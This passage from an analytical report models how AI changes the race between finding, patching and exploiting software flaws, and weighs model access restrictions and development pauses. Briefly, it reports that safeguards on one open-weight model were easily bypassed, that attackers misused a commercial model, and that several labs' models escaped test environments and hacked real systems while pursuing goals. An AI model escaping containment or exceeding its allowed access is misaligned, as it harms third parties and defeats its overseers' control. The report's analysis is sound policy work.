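
Making flaw arrivals, patches and attacks all four times faster left the usual number of open flaws unchanged, but exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because everything happened four times as often. When arrivals and attacks sped up but patching did not, the number of open flaws grew and exploits reached 13.23.

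The exact figures should be treated with caution. In the attackers-only case, 20 flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so in a steady state attackers would exploit at least 17.5, not 13.23. The fourfold increase in the equal case depends on flaws continuing to arrive four times as fast indefinitely. In the worked example above, faster discovery uses up the old flaws, and arrivals fall back to the rate at which programmers add new ones. An equal speed-up could then raise attacks only temporarily.

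Spare patching capacity greatly reduced exploits in the same model. With 100 flaws arriving per unit of time, raising the patching rate from 100 to 200 cut exploits from 6.79 to 0.29. A team that can only just keep up on average falls behind whenever reports arrive in a burst, and attackers can exploit the unpatched flaws while it catches up.

Cosandal and colleagues reached a harsher result by letting attackers attract other attackers, as happens when criminals share an exploit. In their model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they clear the repair queue. One example had these rates:

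| | Before AI | Both sides twice as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Repair, after allowing for new flaws | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No finite limit |

After the doubling, repair is easily fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. The average is infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps growing, not because every flaw is attacked endlessly.

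The doubling is unequal because it applies to the rate at which attackers recruit others but not to the rate at which they finish and leave, so their net growth almost quadruples. The infinite average also requires an unlimited supply of attackers. When Cosandal and colleagues let attackers lose interest over time, the average stayed finite. The more useful result is that defenders with a fixed budget do best when the rate of discovery equals the rate of repair net of new flaws, so spending the whole budget on either one is wasteful.

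This advice conflicts with Faghani's warning about discovery because the two models differ on when a flaw becomes dangerous. Cosandal and colleagues assume attackers can look for a flaw from the day a programmer creates it, so defenders always benefit from finding it sooner. Faghani assumes the danger begins when defenders discover the flaw. The first assumption becomes more realistic the more often attackers independently find the same flaws as defenders.

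Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, offer a clearer reason why equal tools can favour attackers. Defenders have more steps to complete, and although AI speeds up most of them, Landolt and colleagues assume that installation still takes nine weeks. Adding up the average wait for each step, using their estimates for two models, gives this timetable for a single flaw:

| Model both sides use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Patch installed everywhere |
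|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Week 39 | Week 35 | Week 44 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Week 7 | Week 10 | Week 19 |

Attackers have an exploit for about four weeks before the last machine is safe with the older model, and for about 12 weeks with the newer one, even though defenders finish 25 weeks sooner. This timetable leaves out attackers who work backwards from the patch. In the full model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, while the defenders' overall losses hardly changed. When defenders had Mythos and attackers had only the previous model, the frequency fell to 0.26.

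In Landolt and colleagues' model, testing and writing patches affected defenders' losses more than any other steps. CSET had expected little from faster patch writing because its analysis started when a flaw became public, by which time most patches were ready. Landolt and colleagues start before anyone has found the flaw, so the time spent preparing a patch also affects losses.

### Why more searching may help attackers first

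*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. It compares software to a border that an army has to defend. With few troops on each side, the attacker can concentrate on a gap, but with enough troops, the defender can cover the whole border.

Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and the two searches are independent. The number of flaws that only the attackers know is then

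A × (1 − D ÷ N)

If N is 100 and each side finds 10 flaws, attackers have nine that defenders have missed. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. At 90 each, they have nine again, and at 100 they have none. More investment therefore helps attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected better automated tools to follow this pattern, unless attackers and defenders began to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

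The formula assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders have found it, but attackers can still use it until it is repaired. Suppose defenders can repair only 40 flaws in the period, and which ones they repair is unrelated to what the attackers know.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders repair every find | Usable by attackers if defenders can repair only 40 |
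|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 54 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

With limited repairs, defenders never gain the advantage. Beyond 40 flaws, each discovery lengthens the defenders' queue and gives attackers another flaw to exploit. The shift that Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted therefore depends on repair capacity growing along with discovery, or on defenders having enough time to clear the queue before attackers search as thoroughly as defenders do.

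*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a June 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies a similar argument to current models. Before AI, attackers and defenders examined only a small part of the world's code and seldom found the same flaws. Models can search nearly all of it, which should eventually leave attackers with few undiscovered flaws. The post predicts that 2026 and 2027 will be dangerous in the meantime, because users install patches slowly. Its optimism depends on a guess that Mythos and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they searched.

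The number of attacks depends on more than the number of usable flaws. The post notes that about 4,000 vulnerabilities received a critical rating in 2025, while CISA added only about 240 to its list of exploited ones. It attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise argues that a shortage of skilled people has held attacks back and that AI could remove this limit. If so, attacks could rise sharply even if the supply of flaws shrank. But if attackers ignore most flaws because one way in is enough, extra labour would mainly let them reach more victims through the flaws they already use.

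### Which numbers are measured

Fixing capacity is the easiest part of the model to measure, because organisations record when they receive and close reports. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) used such dates to estimate how many people were working and how much they completed.

They checked the method against a logistics company's staffing records. It estimated 107 active staff in the company's latest period, when the records showed about 103, and 14 completed jobs a day when the actual number was 15. It did worse during a short period of change, estimating 33 jobs a day when the company was completing 24.

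The company's output fell by about half between 2019 and the period after April 2020, although the number of staff fell much less. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to μ. Some of the fall may reflect a shorter queue, which left staff with fewer tickets to close. Estimated capacity for OSS-Fuzz projects varied even more, between about 31 and 273, while the number of active repairers stayed near 235. A model with a constant μ, like the worked example, leaves out these swings.

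Yun and colleagues studied 4,410 flaws from the same projects and found that a few repairs took far longer than the rest, so the queue stayed long well after a burst of reports. In their simulation, moving the same total effort to the busiest times cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90%. But they treated 260 projects as a single queue, and someone who maintains a font library can't easily repair a video player.

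The other quantities are less certain:

| Quantity | What the evidence provides |
|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws, U | Rough estimates for a few programs |
| New flaws a month, η | Historical rates for a few projects, with little on AI-written code |
| Speed of discovery, λ | Counts of findings, but seldom for the same code and the same effort |
| Fixing capacity, μ | Measured from report and repair dates |
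| Time to install | Measured, mostly before the surge of 2026 |
| Time to exploit | Measured in tests and some real attacks |
| Growth in attackers | Illustrative values |
| Danger of a reported flaw compared with an undiscovered one | No direct measurement |

Landolt and colleagues' detailed model relies heavily on judgement. They based the nine weeks for installation on industry data, but took the speeds of discovery, patching and exploitation from five copies of GPT-5.1, each of which played a different security expert and estimated the speeds from benchmark results. When they varied these estimates, giving defenders a new AI model first was still best in at least 80% of trials. This checks whether the conclusion holds despite disagreements among the simulated experts, but doesn't account for any mistake that all five copies share.

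Faghani suggests estimating how a backlog affects risk by comparing a company's unfixed flaws with its later incidents and near misses. A company could use the same records to check whether attackers exploit reported flaws more often than flaws it had not yet found. In the worked example, whether a faster search reduces attacks in its first year depends on the answer.

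## How much time slower AI progress would give defenders

The company in the worked example would need almost two years to clear its queue at 50 repairs a month, or about nine months at 100. It would suffer fewer attacks if slower AI progress kept the same search tool from attackers for more of that time.

### Calculating the head start

The head start, from defenders' first use of an AI capability to attackers' effective use of it, depends on three delays:

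head start = lag + attackers' adoption delay − defenders' access delay

The lag is the time between the release of the first model with the capability and the release of a similar model that attackers can use freely, usually an open-weight one. The adoption delay is the time attackers then take to use that model in working attacks. The access delay is how long defenders wait for access to the first model.

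Barry of Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that in October 2026 open-weight models trailed closed models, which people can use only through their makers' services, by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list closed models with similar scores: GPT-5.4 (March) at 157, GPT-5.5 (April) at 162 and Mythos Preview (April) at 165. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

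The lag in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December. That figure includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights came out, so the lag at release was 64 days, which is the better measure of defenders' head start. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure also includes some weeks after GLM-5.3's release, so the cybersecurity lag at release was probably nearer five months.

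General ability may be a poor guide to hacking ability. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's skill at writing exploits before releasing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, which again gives a lag of about five months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

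The adoption delay is harder to measure. According to Booz Allen Hamilton's consultancy report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August 2026. Skilled groups therefore probably need weeks or months to adopt new AI capabilities.

The table assumes one month. It also assumes that defenders find a flaw on their first day of access, that the fix comes out 100 days later, and that half of the machines still unpatched then install it every 55 days, based on Verizon's half-life.

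| Defender | Access delay | Head start with a six-month lag | Machines still vulnerable when it ends | Head start with a three-month lag | Machines still vulnerable when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with early access | None | 7 months | 25% | 4 months | 78% |
| Company that waits for a public model | 2 months | 5 months | 53% | 2 months | 100% |
| Volunteer who waits for a free scanner | 6 months | 1 month | 100% | −2 months | 100% |

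A negative head start means attackers begin first. One extra month would cut the bank's 25% to about 17%, but it wouldn't help the volunteer, whose fix would still be unfinished.

### How theft and misuse shorten the lag

The open-weight lag matters only if attackers have no quicker way to get the capability. If thieves copied a closed model's weights on the day its maker finished training it, the lag would be zero. With a month's adoption delay, even the bank would have only a one-month head start, and the company waiting for a public model would start a month after the attackers.

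Attackers can also misuse a public model by getting around its safeguards. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that spies had used its Claude model to carry out almost all of a hacking campaign. For attackers who can do this, the lag ends when the model goes on sale. Safeguards vary a great deal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing a competitor's product with their own. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company's filters for catching misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.

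A head start over human attackers gives defenders no protection against a model that is already running inside its developer's laboratory. In some recent break-ins, no one had stolen the model and no customer was using it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Booz Allen Hamilton describes a July case in which a model found new vulnerabilities and used them to enter another company's live network.

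### Who got early access

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Large software makers such as Mozilla and Microsoft used it that month. OpenAI has its own early-access programme for defenders, Daybreak, and sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

Small organisations mostly had to wait. Volunteers received reports of flaws that Mythos had found in their projects, but they couldn't ask Anthropic for their own scanner until October. A water utility with one technician would have had little use for the model anyway, because the utility can't change the code in its controllers.

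Similar models reached the public in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Paying customers, with safeguards |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Paying customers, with safeguards |
| By September | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, with safeguards that are easy to bypass |

AISI judged GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, so for that task Glasswing's members had little advantage over any company willing to pay OpenAI. Their lead over attackers who wanted an unrestricted model lasted longer. On 29 September, a little more than five months after Glasswing began, Fasano and colleagues announced that models comparable to Mythos were now within attackers' reach.

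Defenders used those months very unevenly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single Firefox release. By November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Some of those reports were recent, but most of the difference probably comes from how many people each project could assign to fixing flaws.

Defenders can also lose access to the models they use. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Customers who relied on Anthropic's models to check their code lost 20 days of their head start, while attackers using open-weight models were unaffected.

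### The argument over restricted access

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability from dangerous people permanently. Society needs the buffer to build resilience against misuse, according to *Helen Toner*, a podcast summary from The Cognitive Revolution. On this view, restricting Mythos made sense as a temporary measure whose value depended on how many repairs reached users before September.

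*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued for adaptation as a complement to limits on AI systems. A limit that delays attackers, for example, gives a hospital more time to install its updates.

Permanent restrictions would be much harder to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares them with controls on nuclear weapons, which required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI developers can't recall copies of a model file that people have already downloaded.

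AISI found in July that open-weight models still lagged by four to seven months, so Uren (2026) was premature in concluding in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that they had closed the gap and that restricting Mythos no longer mattered. But the restriction could only have given defenders a few months, and Uren was right that organisations had to prepare for the capability to spread.

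Restrictions and high prices can also get in defenders' way. Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy check a reported flaw. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small project could use the cheaper models to find its own flaws, so when a buffer ends, some defenders gain a tool they couldn't previously afford.

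### Three kinds of slowdown

A slowdown could mean that only the leading laboratories pause, that all developers pause, or that the technology stops improving. Each would affect the maintainer of our scan library quite differently.

Suppose a leading laboratory releases model A in January 2027, and the maintainer learns of 100 flaws that the model finds. The maintainer fixes two a week. Model B, due in July, will find 100 more and write patches good enough for the maintainer to fix four a week. Open-weight developers normally match each model 26 weeks after its release, and attackers then find the same flaws as defenders. Each pause in the table starts in January and lasts 26 weeks.

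| | No slowdown | Only leading laboratories pause | All developers pause | Progress stops at model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get model B | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2028 | Never |
| Attackers match model A | July 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| Flaws unfixed on that date | 48 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Attackers match model B | January 2028 | January 2028 | July 2028 | Never |
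| Flaws unfixed on that date | 44 | 100 | 0 | – |

A pause by the leading laboratories alone does not delay attackers' access to model A, because it already exists and other laboratories are catching up. The pause does postpone the next 100 findings, so the maintainer can clear the first 100 before the next 100 arrive. But it also postpones the better repair tool, and defenders lose their lead on model B. When attackers have a model as capable as B, they can exploit 100 unfixed flaws instead of 44.

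Most of that harm comes from the missing repair tool. If model B found more flaws but didn't speed up the maintainer's work, 96 flaws would be unfixed in January 2028 without the pause and 100 with it. A pause by the leaders therefore harms defenders only a little if the next model is mainly better at finding flaws, but a lot if it is much better at repairing them.

The example assumes that open-weight developers would keep to their schedule if the leaders paused. But they may learn from the leaders' models and published methods. If so, the pause would slow them too. The example also assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model. If they could misuse model B as soon as it went on sale, they would have 148 unfixed flaws to exploit in July 2027 without the pause, and 100 in January 2028 with it. So the pause would help defenders against attackers who steal or misuse the leaders' models,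 but could hurt them against attackers who rely on open-weight ones.

When all developers pause, the head start on model A doubles from six months to 12, and the maintainer finishes in time. This is also the hardest case to arrange. After Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh, but the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the idea and neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up. Even a worldwide pause would leave GLM-5.3 on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

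AI progress could plateau without any agreement to slow it. Attackers still match model A in July, when 48 flaws are unfixed, but the maintainer fixes those by December and no stronger model arrives to find more. Both sides then search with the same tool, and each further flaw takes more effort to find, as long as programmers don't add flaws faster than the maintainer removes them. But nobody could tell whether the plateau was permanent, so an organisation that cut its security team after two quiet years could be badly exposed if progress resumed.

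### What Anthropic delayed in 2026

METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, a six-month lag covers as much progress as a year used to, but a hospital with a monthly maintenance window has six chances to install patches in that time instead of twelve.

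*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, called for new laws to control the pace of AI development but described stopping it as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and make the model's behaviour more reliable, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

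This was separate from Anthropic's pause in releases, though some coverage, including Johnson's, treated it as a six-week delay to a model's release. Anthropic was already holding back new frontier models from general sale until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one of them. The pause in releases affects the head start more directly because those models already exist. It keeps attackers from misusing them but also keeps most defenders from using them.

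Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so the two sets of results are not independent.

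| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

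The six-week delay amounts to only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods do more because they repeat with every new AI model. Over six generations, the 14-day waits themselves would add up to 84 days. The estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout. Häggström (2026) still found the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

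*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can erase much of one company's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the world gets a dangerous capability.

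Delaying attackers' access by two or three days would make almost no difference to defenders. The bank in the first example would have about 24% of its machines still vulnerable instead of 25%. The delay could matter far more if it led to stronger security that prevented a theft of the model weights, because that would preserve attackers' lag of several months. The table's estimates don't include that benefit, and no one has measured how much safer the weights have become.

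### Time, repairs or faster progress

People who want a long slowdown think the outcome depends on how much time is available. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, reads METR's findings as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away and wants an aggressive slowdown or pause within 6 to 12 months. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the US negotiates with China, because making the risks very small would take many years and the US lead is much shorter than that. They worry mainly about losing control of AI rather than about unpatched software, but a similar argument applies to security, because testing an update, visiting a pumping station or certifying a medical device takes time however good the model is.

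Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. For vulnerabilities, that would mean paying maintainers, finding forgotten copies of Java and giving small utilities an engineer. In the worked example with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, doubling fixing capacity cleared the queue about 15 months sooner, a bigger gain than any of the waiting periods would bring.

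Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, bases his optimism on fast AI progress. Stronger models helped Mozilla find and repair hundreds of flaws, and coding agents got better at repair between 2025 and 2026. But AI has improved at least as much at exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Cyber exploited almost six times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, while the best agents on PatchBench still failed about 40% of hard repairs. Mozilla also has paid engineers and automatic updates, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen with an old controller or a library maintained by a volunteer.

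Time and fixing capacity each make the other more valuable, because the number of repairs made during a pause is its length in weeks multiplied by the weekly repair rate. A 26-week pause lets our maintainer make 52 repairs, or 104 with a second engineer who works at the same speed. If nobody maintains the library, a pause of any length produces no repairs. Faster progress raises the weekly rate, but it also brings forward the date when attackers can use the next model. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the work a new model can do without waiting for a person. It can evidently do a good deal at Chrome but almost nothing at a pumping station.

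### Why repairs made in a slow period may not be enough

A long pause could leave a program looking safer than it is. If AI progress had stopped for five years when Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model, Mozilla could have run it on Firefox every night and fixed everything it found. Repeated runs would probably have found fewer and fewer new flaws, but many of the flaws Mythos later found might have remained. Once progress resumed, attackers with a Mythos-class model could have found them as easily as without the pause.

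Extra time helps with flaws that the current model has some chance of noticing. If one run has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, 300 runs have a 95% chance. If the model can't follow the reasoning needed to see the flaw, more runs won't help, though a stronger model might find it on its first attempt.

Results on AISI's hardest simulated network are a similar warning about well-secured systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed, under conditions that favoured the attacker. A company that had tested its own network against the older model could easily have concluded that the network was secure.

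Work that doesn't depend on finding each flaw should last longer. Rewriting a parser in Rust prevents most memory errors, including ones that no current model can find. Unplugging a controller's modem keeps outsiders from reaching any of its flaws, and removing an unused program removes every flaw in it. But a stronger model may still find logic errors in the new parser or another route into the controller's network.

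Faster updating also remains useful as models improve. If the hospital uses a year of slower AI progress to cut its 60-day wait to ten days, it will install each later fix 50 days sooner, including fixes for flaws that nobody can yet find.
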